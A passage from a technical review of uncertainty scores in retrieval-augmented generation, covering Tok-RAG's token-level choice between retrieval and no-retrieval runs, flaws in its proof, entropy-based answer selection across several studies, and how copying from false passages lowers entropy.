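The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the passages give "Wembley" a probability of 0.9 and "Old" 0.1, while the model alone gives "Old" 0.7, "Wembley" 0.2 and "The" 0.1. The divergence of the model from the passages is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7), or 1.16 nats. Swapping *P* and *Q* makes the divergence infinite, because the passages give "The" zero probability.

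Xu and colleagues assume that a model first infers a hidden concept, roughly what the text is about, and then predicts words that fit it. Retrieved passages about a cup final may shift the inferred concept from "football clubs and their grounds" to "the 2024 FA Cup final". Here *z*_R is the concept that the passages suggest, and *z* is any other concept the model might use. The prediction with retrieval is a weighted average of the predictions under all the concepts.

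The weight of *z* relative to *z*_R depends on how well each concept explains the passages. Let *p*_R be the distribution of the retrieved text, meaning the distribution a language model would learn if its training data were only those passages. After some approximations, the logarithm of the relative weight is proportional to

−(KL(*p*_R ‖ *p*(· | *z*)) − KL(*p*_R ‖ *p*(· | *z*_R)))

The researchers call the first divergence the benefit and the second the detriment. The benefit is large when the passages differ greatly from what the model would predict under its own concept *z*, and so contain something new to it. The detriment is large when the model predicts the passages badly even under the concept they suggest. The researchers interpret this as resistance to text that contradicts the model's knowledge. When the benefit exceeds the detriment, *z* gets less weight than *z*_R, and the passages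 have more influence on the prediction.

Nobody can compute these divergences directly, because the concepts are hidden. The researchers therefore replace them with two distances between next-token distributions, each the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

- *d*_R, from the retrieval run to the passage distribution *p*_R
- *d*₀, from the retrieval run to the no-retrieval run

According to the theory, benefit exceeds detriment when *d*_R is smaller than *d*₀, meaning that the retrieval run's prediction is closer to the passages than to the model's own knowledge. In that case, the system should accept the retrieval run's token.

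### How Tok-RAG chooses a token

The two runs give the no-retrieval and retrieval distributions, but *p*_R must be estimated, and most of the method is for estimating it. The estimate uses the network's internal layers, of which LLaMA-2-7B has 32. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. A mechanism called attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.

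1. Run the model with and without passages on the same prefix. If both runs predict the same token, keep it and go on to the next position.
2. Find the layer where the retrieval run has finished picking out relevant passage text and starts to combine it with the model's own knowledge. To do this, take the layer with the most attention to the passages. Then take the first layer where the two runs clearly differ in how much their word predictions change from the layer before. Average the two layer numbers and round down, so 22 and 25 give layer 23.
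3. At that layer, score every passage token in two ways: by the attention it receives, and by how similar it is in meaning to the token whose logit rises most between that layer and the last. Multiply the two scores and apply a softmax. The result is the estimate of *p*_R.
4. Convert each of the three distributions into one vector by averaging the word embeddings, weighted by the model's scores for the words.
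5. Measure the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between the retrieval run's vector and each of the other two. If the retrieval vector is at least as close to the passage vector as to the no-retrieval vector, choose the retrieval run's token. Otherwise choose the other run's token.
6. Add the chosen token to both runs and repeat.

In the researchers' example, the question is who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. The retrieval run predicts "Wole" and "Soyinka" correctly but then gives 1980. The no-retrieval run gets the name wrong but predicts the right year, 1986. Tok-RAG takes the name from the first run and the year from the second. Choosing either whole answer would leave a mistake in the output, because each run gets one part wrong.

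The layer search is based on a pattern that Xu and colleagues measured in LLaMA-2-7B. Attention to the passages peaked in the first few layers, peaked again around layer 23, and then fell. The difference between the runs stayed very small until about the same layer and then rose sharply. The researchers found a similar pattern in OPT and Mistral. Choosing the layer separately for each token gave a higher AUROC than using any fixed layer.

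But these curves are averages, and the two attention peaks can be close in height. For OPT on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, attention was 0.82 at layer 4 and 0.90 at layer 24. The early peak may be higher at some individual tokens. Averaging layer 4 with layer 25 would give layer 14, well before the point the method is meant to find.

Another problem is that the printed formula for *p*_R would make the estimate almost flat. Each of the two scores in step 3 is itself the output of a softmax, so their product lies between 0 and 1. The final softmax raises *e* to that power, which gives a number between 1 and 2.72, so no passage token can get more than 2.72 times the weight of another. With 500 passage tokens, the highest possible weight is 0.005, while an even spread would give each token 0.002. The estimate's vector would therefore be close to a plain average of all the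 words in the passages. But the AUROC changed noticeably with the choice of layer, which is hard to explain if the estimate is always nearly flat, so the code may use a sharper formula than the paper.

Tok-RAG needs only two generations, like the confidence rules, but it also needs the hidden states and attention weights, which restricts it to open-weight models.

### Whether the proof supports the rule

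The proof doesn't establish two results that the rule needs. Benefit and detriment must be equal exactly when the distances are equal, and benefit must exceed detriment whenever *d*_R is smaller than *d*₀.

It first assumes that benefit equals detriment and argues that the no-retrieval and passage distributions must then be identical. If they are, the retrieval run is equally far from both. But the rule has to infer from the distances, and equal distances don't imply identical distributions. Suppose the model alone gives "Old" 0.8 and "Wembley" 0.2, the passages give them 0.2 and 0.8, and the retrieval run gives each 0.5. Both distances are 0.6, although the no-retrieval and passage distributions are very different.

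There is also an error in the forward direction. The difference between two KL divergences is a sum over all possible passages:

Σᵣ *p*_R(*r*) ln(*p*(*r* | *z*)/*p*(*r* | *z*_R))

Positive and negative terms can cancel, so the proof is wrong to drop the sum and infer from a zero total that the logarithm is zero for every passage. Suppose *p*_R gives two passages a probability of 0.5 each. Concept *z* gives them 0.4 and 0.2, concept *z*_R gives them 0.2 and 0.4, and both spread the rest over other passages. Benefit and detriment are then both 0.57 nats, even though the two concepts give the passages different probabilities.

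For the ordering, the proof relies on an earlier result that benefit minus detriment rises as *d*_R falls. This conflicts with a rule whose threshold, *d*₀, changes from token to token. Consider two tokens:

| Token | *d*_R | *d*₀ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | no retrieval |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | retrieval |

Since *d*_R is smaller for A, benefit minus detriment should be larger for A than for B. But the rule treats it as negative for A and positive for B, which can't be right if the earlier result holds for every token. Xu and colleagues call that result approximate, which allows for exceptions, but then the theory can't guarantee the right decision at any particular token.

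The argument for the earlier result also has a gap. It relies on an upper and a lower limit on *d*_R both falling as benefit minus detriment rises, but *d*_R could still rise while staying between them. The lower limit doesn't always fall, either. Leaving out constants, as the proof does, the lower limit is exp(−(benefit − detriment)) − √(2 × detriment). With a benefit of 2, reducing the detriment from 1 to 0.5 raises this limit from −1.05 to −0.78. A negative lower limit adds no information, because a distance can't be negative.

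The definitions create another difficulty because neither divergence includes the next token. Both compare distributions over passages, so for a given pair of concepts they are the same at every position in the answer. The theory is meant to explain why retrieval helps with Soyinka's name and harms the year a few tokens later, but these two quantities can't change from one token to the next.

The definitions also don't refer to truth. A false page stating that United play at Wembley is new to the model, so it has a large "benefit". If the model readily follows the page, the "detriment" is small. The theory then predicts a net benefit, but the resulting token is wrong, so the test labels it a detriment. The researchers justify the term "benefit" by considering perfect passages, whose distribution would match the truth. That assumption excludes false passages, which are the cases where a user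 most needs a warning.

These gaps don't affect the measured AUROCs. Tok-RAG can still be a useful rule of thumb, and its results on WikiText-103 and ASQA suggest that comparing the retrieval run with the passages provides some information beyond confidence alone. But the support for it comes from those experiments, and there is no proof that it will carry over to other models or collections.

### Accuracy on whole answers

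Xu and colleagues also used Tok-RAG with LLaMA-2-7B to generate complete answers. They varied the share of irrelevant passages in the prompt, using ones the retriever had ranked in its top ten but that didn't help answer the question. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the exact reference answer. The comparison included five other methods, which filter the passages with an extra model or train the language model to handle bad ones.

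| Dataset | Irrelevant passages | Ordinary RAG | Best other method | Tok-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 43.8% | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0% | 81.9% | 82.5% | 85.7% |
| WebQuestions | 100% | 23.9% | 30.7% | 32.9% |
| WebQuestions | 0% | 53.1% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| SQuAD | 100% | 8.6% | 10.7% | 12.8% |
| SQuAD | 0% | 67.2% | 67.5% | 68.1% |

Tok-RAG did best in every row, without extra training. Compared with ordinary RAG, it gained 9.7 points on TriviaQA when all the passages were irrelevant and 3.8 when none were. The gains on SQuAD were smaller, and only 0.3 points when 80% of the passages were irrelevant.

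The table lacks the model's accuracy without any passages, which is the natural benchmark when every passage is irrelevant. If LLaMA-2-7B alone answered 55% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, Tok-RAG's 53.5% would mean it had undone most of the damage from retrieval. If the model alone got 45%, Tok-RAG would have beaten it despite the irrelevant passages, which would be more surprising. The experiment also left out the log-probability and entropy rules, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a user could get by just choosing the token predicted with more confidence.

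Irrelevant passages are also an easier test than false ones. A passage about another club's ground is unlikely to change the model's answer, but a page that states a false answer can. If the model adopts that answer, its predictions with retrieval move close to the passages, and Tok-RAG's rule favours the false token. The simpler rules would also favour it if the model's confidence in it were high.

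### Newer models and methods

The AUROC figures come from older models. OPT dates from 2022 and the other two from 2023, and all three have about seven billion parameters. They also appear to be base models, whose confidence tends to be better calibrated than that of the post-trained assistants people use. Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models or a reply to the proof, so it is unknown whether the rules would now do better or worse.

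Recent work still compares sources at each token but has mostly stopped simply choosing between two runs. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a method that compares a version of the model using the context with one using its memory. It acts only when their next-token distributions differ enough, so it leaves most tokens on which they agree unchanged. It then adjusts the original distribution towards one source, depending on the entropy of each and on how far the user has told the model to rely on the documents. The user's instruction adds information that the entropies lack, because a user may know that a collection is reliable even when the model assigns its contents low probability.

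That method computes entropy over only the *K* most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Like the truncation discussed earlier, this can hide doubt spread over many tokens. With a *K* of 10, the entropy of distribution B (one token at 0.7 and thirty at 0.01) drops from 1.63 nats to 0.60.

*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores each document separately. At every token, a document's confidence is one minus the entropy of the model's prediction from that document, so a document can influence the name in an answer strongly and the date weakly. The method combines this with a second confidence score computed once per document. Xu and colleagues pooled all the passages into one retrieval run, so their method can't show which passage caused a change.

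*Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also combines an answer from memory with one based on the retrieved text, token by token. It reports accuracy gains of up to 12.1% over other RAG systems on five question-answering datasets. These gains come from a complete system that includes additional training, so they don't show how often the more confident token is right.

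A new test of the two simple rules would be more informative with better labels. *CORTEX* (2026) evaluates a detector on RAGTruth and HalluRAG, datasets that mark hallucinated content within RAG answers, using models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Such labels don't mark a true statement as wrong just because its wording differs from a reference text. But they usually measure whether the retrieved passages support a statement, so someone would still need to check the facts to test whether retrieval made a token true or false.

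## How well the comparison works on whole answers

Whole answers are easier to mark right or wrong than single tokens, so tests on them better reflect what a user would gain. Soudani and colleagues ran the most detailed test. Their published percentages for Llama-2-chat imply that choosing the answer with the lower predictive entropy would have beaten always using retrieval by 3.1 percentage points on TriviaQA and 1.1 on Natural Questions. It would have done 0.5 points worse on PopQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure subjects.

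### Five conditions on uncertainty

Soudani and colleagues give five conditions for how a good uncertainty score should change when passages are added to the prompt. Here they are, applied to the stadium question.

| Case | Answer without passages | Answer with passages | The passages | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | name Old Trafford | fall |
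| Wrong answer kept | Wembley | Wembley | name Old Trafford | rise |
| Retrieval corrects | Wembley | Old Trafford | name Old Trafford | fall |
| Retrieval breaks | Old Trafford | Wembley | name Old Trafford | rise |
| Irrelevant passage | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | concern something else | stay about the same |

The conditions for corrected and broken answers follow from the lemma that a false answer should have higher uncertainty than a true one. The other three are based on intuition. All five assume that the passages are true and don't contradict each other about the question. Without that assumption, a page that wrongly gives Wembley as the answer would count as support for Wembley, and the conditions would require uncertainty to fall.

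No condition covers a model that switches from one wrong answer to another, such as from Anfield to Wembley. Soudani and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which affects a large share of the questions.

### The experiment

The test used 2,889 questions from Natural Questions and 3,000 each from TriviaQA and PopQA. For every question, Llama-2-chat (7 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B each generated ten answers at a temperature of 1, and the researchers used these answers to estimate uncertainty. They graded the most likely answer by exact match with the reference answer.

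They ran each question without passages, with a random passage from the collection, with passages from three retrievers, and with a "gold" passage chosen because it should contain the answer. For PopQA, the gold passage was the summary of the relevant Wikipedia article, though the summary may sometimes lack the answer. The results below for retrieved passages come from Contriever, a retriever that matches questions to passages by meaning.

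The printed formula for predictive entropy has no length normalisation. Soudani and colleagues also define a length-normalised probability and note that the formula can use it, but they don't specify which version they ran. Their results for another measure, MARS, suggest they used the length-normalised version, though only the code could confirm this. MARS multiplies each token's log-probability by a weight for its importance to the meaning. If no weight is above 1, MARS can't give a higher entropy than the unnormalised sum, but it gives a higher entropy than the reported predictive entropy in all 36 averages.

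Length normalisation matters here because the RAG prompt limits answers to ten tokens and the no-retrieval prompt sets no limit. Without normalisation, shorter answers alone would lower entropy in the RAG run. Normalisation makes length an unlikely explanation for a fall, but the limit could still lower entropy by removing the choice between a bare name and a full sentence.

### What passages do to average entropy

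| Model | Dataset | No passage | Irrelevant | Retrieved | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | PopQA | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| | Natural Questions | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| | TriviaQA | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| | Natural Questions | 1.98 | 1.28 | 1.46 | 1.32 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The irrelevant and gold runs use the same prompt, so the difference between them comes from the passage. For Llama on PopQA, entropy falls by 0.95. An irrelevant passage, together with the change of prompt, accounts for 0.18 of this, and the content of the gold passage accounts for the other 0.77. For Mistral on PopQA, more than half of the fall occurs with an irrelevant passage. On Natural Questions, Mistral's entropy is lower with an irrelevant passage than with the gold one.

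Soudani and colleagues conclude that adding any context, relevant or not, lowers uncertainty. This fits the PopQA results, but on TriviaQA an irrelevant passage raised predictive entropy for both models.

The fall in Llama's average entropy on PopQA with irrelevant passages must have come from questions where the answer changed, because entropy rose slightly (0.90 to 0.91) where the answer stayed the same. Entropy for unchanged answers rose more on Natural Questions (2.07 to 2.25) and TriviaQA (0.87 to 1.16). Irrelevant passages therefore seem to make Llama replace some uncertain answers with different, lower-entropy ones, rather than lower the entropy of answers it keeps. Mistral behaved differently on Natural Questions, where entropy fell from 2.23 to 1.78 even for unchanged answers.

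Some of the new answers may be refusals. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave newer models random passages with TriviaQA questions that the models had answered correctly without passages. Instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B declined to answer 98% of these questions, and instruction-tuned Llama 4 declined 59%. Refusals were probably rarer in the earlier experiment, whose prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge. When a model does refuse, entropy can be low because declining was very likely, and it then doesn't measure the model's confidence in any answer to the question.

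Relevant passages don't always raise a model's confidence in an answer it already had right. When Llama-2 kept a right answer, its average entropy fell on PopQA and Natural Questions but rose slightly on TriviaQA. Yeh and Li compared mean log-probabilities on questions that each model got right both without documents and with relevant ones. The documents significantly raised confidence for all three models on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but for only one model on PopQA and none on Natural Questions.

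### How often the lower-entropy answer is right

The share of cases that meet each condition is more useful than the average, which can fall even if many individual cases rise. Soudani and colleagues don't report the number of questions in each group, so the sizes below are inferred from their percentages. The table covers Llama-2-chat with retrieved passages, and each percentage is the share of the group in which predictive entropy moved in the required direction.

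| Case | Entropy should | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | fall | 60% of 309 | 46% of 1,063 | 66% of 349 |
| Wrong answer kept | rise | 48% of 163 | 44% of 201 | 42% of 73 |
| Retrieval corrects | fall | 77% of 437 | 70% of 390 | 88% of 523 |
| Retrieval breaks | rise | 51% of 258 | 67% of 314 | 38% of 131 |
| None of these | | 1,722 | 1,032 | 1,924 |

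The bottom row consists mostly of questions where the model gave two different wrong answers. It covers about a third of TriviaQA and around 60% of the other two datasets. Choosing between the runs can't help on any of these questions.

Choosing the answer with the lower entropy affects accuracy only where retrieval corrects or breaks an answer. The rule keeps a correction if entropy falls with retrieval, and restores the original right answer if entropy rises, so the percentages directly measure how often the rule chooses correctly on these questions. On PopQA the rule keeps 88% of corrections, partly because entropy falls in most cases of every kind. Always choosing retrieval would keep 100% of corrections but restore no broken answers.

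Averaging the two percentages gives the AUROC of the yes-or-no decision, which is 0.64 on Natural Questions, 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on PopQA. These values are within the range of the token-level results of Xu and colleagues.

The next table shows how many correct answers each score would gain or lose compared with always using retrieval. On Natural Questions, predictive entropy recovers 132 answers that retrieval had made wrong and loses 99 that retrieval had corrected, for a net gain of 33.

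| Score used to choose | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | +33 | +94 | −15 |
| Semantic entropy | +56 | +112 | +7 |
| Perfect choice | +258 | +314 | +131 |

On PopQA, retrieval corrected four times as many answers as it broke, so rejecting 12% of the corrections lost more correct answers than restoring 38% of the broken ones gained. Semantic entropy does better on all three datasets, but it achieves only 5% to 36% of the possible gain.

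Scores based only on agreement between sampled answers favour retrieval even more strongly. One such score, EigV, showed a rise in uncertainty in only 21% to 39% of the cases where retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one, probably because all ten samples copy the same phrase from the passage.

The labels have two weaknesses. First, the no-retrieval prompt sets no length limit, so it probably produces more answers such as "Old Trafford stadium", which exact matching marks wrong. Some apparent corrections may therefore be changes of wording. Second, the researchers assigned cases from the reference answers without checking what the retrieved passages stated. If a passage supports the model's wrong answer or doesn't address the question, there is no reason to expect entropy to rise, but the test still counts a fall as a failure. In a second version, they used a classifier to compare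 answers with passages. This version introduced a different error by treating neutral passages as supporting the answer, but the pattern of results was similar.

### Adjusting uncertainty for support from the passages

Soudani and colleagues then tried to repair the scores by multiplying the RAG answer's uncertainty *U* by a factor that depends on the passages:

*U*(corrected) = (*k*₄ − *α*) × *U*

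*α* = *k*₁ × *same* + *k*₂ × *support*(old answer) + *k*₃ × *support*(new answer)

Here *same* is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the two answers mean the same thing, and *support* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the passages support an answer. In the best version, *support* came from MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents. The researchers chose the weights *k*₁ to *k*₄ using 300 labelled questions per dataset, which gave 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20.

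If the checks were perfect, the factors would be:

| Case | *α* | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answer kept | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Retrieval corrects | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Retrieval breaks | 0.05 | 1.15 |

Suppose the model's uncertainty is 0.60 for Old Trafford without passages and 0.55 for Wembley with them. With uncorrected scores, the comparison selects Wembley. If the passages support Old Trafford, the correction raises Wembley's uncertainty to 0.63, so the comparison selects Old Trafford.

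The correction improved AUROC for separating right RAG answers from wrong ones.

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.649 → 0.699 | 0.682 → 0.719 | 0.616 → 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.675 → 0.759 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.638 → 0.725 |

The correction also helps in choosing between runs. Compared with always using retrieval, choosing by corrected predictive entropy would give 63 more right answers on Natural Questions and 118 more on TriviaQA, but 3 fewer on PopQA. Choosing by corrected semantic entropy would give 84 more on Natural Questions, 144 more on TriviaQA and 23 more on PopQA.

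The factor can cut uncertainty by 80% but raise it by at most 20%, which limits how much it can help with broken answers. On PopQA, average entropy fell from 1.01 to 0.56 when retrieval broke an answer. Reversing that fall would take a factor of 1.8, and the maximum is 1.2. The share of broken answers that met their condition rose only from 38% to 40%.

Soudani and colleagues see the higher AUROC as evidence that their conditions are the right ones. But on Natural Questions, among the wrong answers that the model kept, the share that met their condition fell from 48% to 37% while AUROC rose. The formula puts nearly all its weight on support for the new answer, so a simpler explanation is that support from reliable passages is itself a good sign that an answer is correct. The results don't include the AUROC for MiniCheck alone, which would show how much the entropy adds.

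In a follow-up, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) studied systems that combine retrieval with step-by-step reasoning. Their method, based on the consistency of the reasoning, raised AUROC by more than 5% on average over the best existing methods.

### Predicting whether a passage is useful

Another approach is to judge the passages and ignore the model's probabilities. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to predict the "utility" of each passage. To create training data, they prompted the answering model with one passage at a time. They then averaged a score for whether the answer was right (1 or 0) and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the passage supported it. At test time, the answering model read five passages, and they used the highest predicted utility among them as the confidence in its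 answer.

The table compares how well perplexity and predicted utility detect wrong answers, measured by AUROC. The RefuNQ dataset includes questions about things that don't exist.

| Dataset | Gemma 2 9B: perplexity / utility | Llama 3.1 8B: perplexity / utility | Mistral 7B: perplexity / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.63 / 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.82 |
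| WebQuestions | 0.52 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.70 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| PopQA | 0.59 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.86 |
| RefuNQ | 0.51 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.80 |

Utility did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Perplexity worked fairly well for Llama but was close to guessing for Gemma on three datasets. Length-normalised entropy from ten sampled answers improved on perplexity by only about 0.02 on average. Most scores based on the model's probabilities had a noticeably lower average AUROC for Gemma 2 27B than for the smaller versions.

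The comparison gives utility an advantage, because the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model and dataset on questions with known answers, while perplexity needs no training. The researchers also counted refusals as wrong, so a confident refusal lowers perplexity's AUROC even when refusing was reasonable.

All these figures describe answers generated with passages. High utility means the model tends to answer correctly when it reads the passage, but it might have answered correctly without it. A user would still need some measure of the no-retrieval answer to decide whether retrieval had helped.

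### A reported correlation of 0.85

*Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much stronger link between entropy and errors, with a correlation of 0.85 between entropy and "hallucination rate" across 2,000 RAG outputs on questions about financial filings. The paper's system accepts a RAG answer if the mean token entropy of its first 30 tokens is low. Otherwise it sends the full documents to a model that can read very long inputs.

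The correlation of 0.85 seems unlikely to be across individual outputs. If each output either is or isn't a hallucination, only a group of outputs can have a hallucination rate. Olufadewa and colleagues found that 6% of outputs with entropy below 0.6 were hallucinations, against 72% of those with entropy above 1.8. If the rate were constant within each range and no outputs fell between the two, the correlation could not exceed about 0.69. A correlation of 0.85 would require either a rate that changes steeply within the ranges or a graded hallucination score for each output, and they don't describe such a score for this analysis.

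Their graph also shows average hallucination rates for bands of entropy, and a correlation computed from such averages would be much higher than one computed from individual outputs. For example, if ten equal groups of outputs have hallucination rates that climb evenly from 5% to 75%, the correlation between group entropy and group rate is 1. Across individual outputs, the correlation is only about 0.46, and entropy has an AUROC of 0.77. *URAG* (2026) reports a group-level correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and uncertainty, where each point is the average for one RAG method. More accurate RAG methods therefore tend to be less uncertain, but this may not help anyone judge a single answer.

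Other details of the study make 0.85 unlikely to carry over to ordinary use:

- The test questions included passages "designed to trigger high predictive entropy". Adding cases where the score should work well raises the correlation.
- The dataset has 1,000 questions but the analysis has 2,000 outputs. If each question supplied two outputs, they aren't independent, and the confidence interval of 0.83 to 0.87 may be too narrow.
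- The description of the method takes entropy from the model that writes the answer, Llama 4 Maverick. The list of models assigns entropy monitoring to Llama 4 Scout. If Scout supplied the entropies, they don't measure the answering model's own confidence.

Olufadewa and colleagues describe their result as similar in size to that of Kuhn and colleagues, but Kuhn and colleagues reported AUROC, which is on a different scale. If entropy followed a normal distribution with the same spread for hallucinated and grounded outputs, a correlation of 0.85 would mean an AUROC of about 0.99.

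Other experiments found much weaker results. *L-RAG* (2026) found that average entropy differed by 0.48 nats between correct and incorrect answers, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, its effect size (Cohen's *d* of 0.44) corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on two parts of the hallucination dataset RAGTruth. Length-normalised entropy had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65, and perplexity 0.46 to 0.64.

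Kuleshova and colleagues suggest why an answer that the model copied correctly from a passage can still have high entropy. Some attention heads, called induction heads, copy patterns from earlier in the prompt. Disabling these heads on questions that the model had answered correctly made the right answer less probable and raised entropy, so copying normally makes the model more confident. But the same heads also seem to activate "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which flatten the output distribution, which raises entropy. Multiplying entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads were raised AUROC to 0.72 and 0.73 for two Llama-2 models on the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

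### From ranking answers to comparing runs

A score that ranks RAG answers well can still be unreliable for choosing between a RAG answer and a no-retrieval answer, as the PopQA results for Llama-2-chat show. The table gives average predictive entropy in each run, with retrieved passages.

| Case | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | right, 0.74 | right, 0.41 |
| Wrong answer kept | wrong, 0.82 | wrong, 0.59 |
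| Retrieval corrects | wrong, 1.42 | right, 0.30 |
| Retrieval breaks | right, 1.01 | wrong, 0.56 |

Within each run, entropy is lower for right answers. Weighting the cases by size, right answers average 0.34 with passages and wrong ones 0.57. Without passages, the averages are 0.81 and 1.34. But when retrieval breaks an answer, the wrong answer at 0.56 looks more certain than the right one it replaced, at 1.01. (With only 131 such questions, this fall was not statistically significant.)

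Retrieved passages lower entropy in every row. Any part of this drop that is the same for all RAG answers doesn't affect AUROC within the RAG run, but it biases the comparison towards retrieval, even when the RAG answer is wrong.

The drop in entropy varies too much between datasets for a fixed allowance to work on all of them. On PopQA, entropy fell by an average of 1.12 when retrieval corrected an answer and 0.45 when it broke one, so requiring a fall of about 0.8 would separate the averages. On TriviaQA, corrections lowered entropy by an average of only 0.71, so the same requirement would reject the typical correction. Entropy rose on average when retrieval broke an answer there, so the unadjusted comparison already favoured the right answer on average.

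Dado and colleagues subtracted the highest token entropy in the RAG answer from the highest in the no-retrieval answer, then correlated the difference with the actual gain from retrieval. They used 3,600 questions from each of three datasets, two models (Falcon-3-10B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two retrievers and three measures of answer quality. The 36 correlations range from −0.04 to 0.56, with a median of 0.33. Only 17 reach 0.35, although Dado and colleagues describe the correlations as 0.35 to 0.55 in most configurations.

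The correlation depended heavily on the quality measure. For the same Llama answers on Natural Questions, it was 0.35 with one measure of similarity to the reference answer and −0.02 with another. The highest token entropy in an answer predicted the gain better than the mean did, as one would expect if the uncertainty is concentrated in a single name.

A trained model given the question, the passages and both answers did better in all 36 configurations, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.89. For each dataset, it needed 24,000 training questions with reference answers. Unlike the entropy difference, it could use the content of the answers and passages.

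## Cases where low uncertainty does not mean a correct answer

When a passage states an answer, the model often copies it and assigns it high probability, whether the passage is true or false.

### How copying changes entropy

In the stadium example, suppose a page wrongly lists Wembley as United's home ground, and copying from it adds a fixed amount *k* to the logit of "Wembley". This multiplies the token's odds by *e* to the power of *k*.

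| Added to the logit of "Wembley" | Old | Wembley | The | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

A small addition leaves probability split between the two grounds, so entropy rises and gives some warning. A large one makes Wembley nearly certain and cuts entropy to a third of its starting value. Entropy can therefore expose a false passage that affects the model weakly, but not one that affects it strongly.

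Models often follow a single source regardless of what they would have answered without it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models did so 97% to 100% of the time when their own knowledge was uncertain, and 94% to 99% when it was certain. These figures count answers, so they don't show how far entropy fell. The paper also cites earlier work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. Swapping one name for another can make a passage incoherent and therefore less believable, so tests that use such crude swaps may understate how often models follow false passages.

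Research on networks' internal computations, known as interpretability research, has begun to trace how copying works. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B-Base prompts such as one stating that Einstein is a friend and asking for the friend's name. They let the model attend to the name only within a chosen window of its 36 layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half. Two groups of layers in the second half, one around layer 20 and one near the end, did almost all the copying. These prompts didn't conflict with the model's knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a passage does.

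In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tested false statements on three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's hidden states when a false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence and when it appeared in a sentence that addressed the question. Subtracting three times this difference could make the models copy from vague passages they would otherwise have ignored. Restoring the right answer after an authoritative false statement took thirty times the difference, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and made the output less fluent. Even then, the models recovered the right answer on only 25% to 74% of PopQA questions.

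This suggests that copying is easier to start than to stop, at least in small models. But the prompt told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which may explain part of the difference.

Switching off the parts of the network that copy is not yet a reliable fix. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed that changing the strength of certain attention heads shifts the balance between factual and false answers. However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads can switch between favouring context and favouring memory when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

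### Choosing among ten passages by entropy

In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how often low entropy leads to a misleading passage. They took 5,008 questions from five datasets, retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer from each passage separately. For each question, they kept the answer whose first token had the lowest entropy. These answers had an average F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) of 0.515, compared with 0.477 for always using the retriever's top-ranked passage. Always choosing the best of the ten answers would have scored 0.729.

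Yet the rule did no better than chance at avoiding misleading passages. First-token entropy averaged 1.22 nats on misleading passages and 1.33 on the rest. The rule picked a misleading passage for 30.3% of questions, compared with an expected 28.9% for a random draw.

Both results can be true because many passages neither help nor mislead. Hsu and colleagues labelled a passage misleading if two AI judges agreed that it was, and supporting if Llama's answer from it exactly matched a reference answer. They labelled the rest neutral, along with the few that met both criteria. The share of exactly matching answers is therefore a good estimate of how often each rule picked a supporting passage.

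| Passage picked | Random draw | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|
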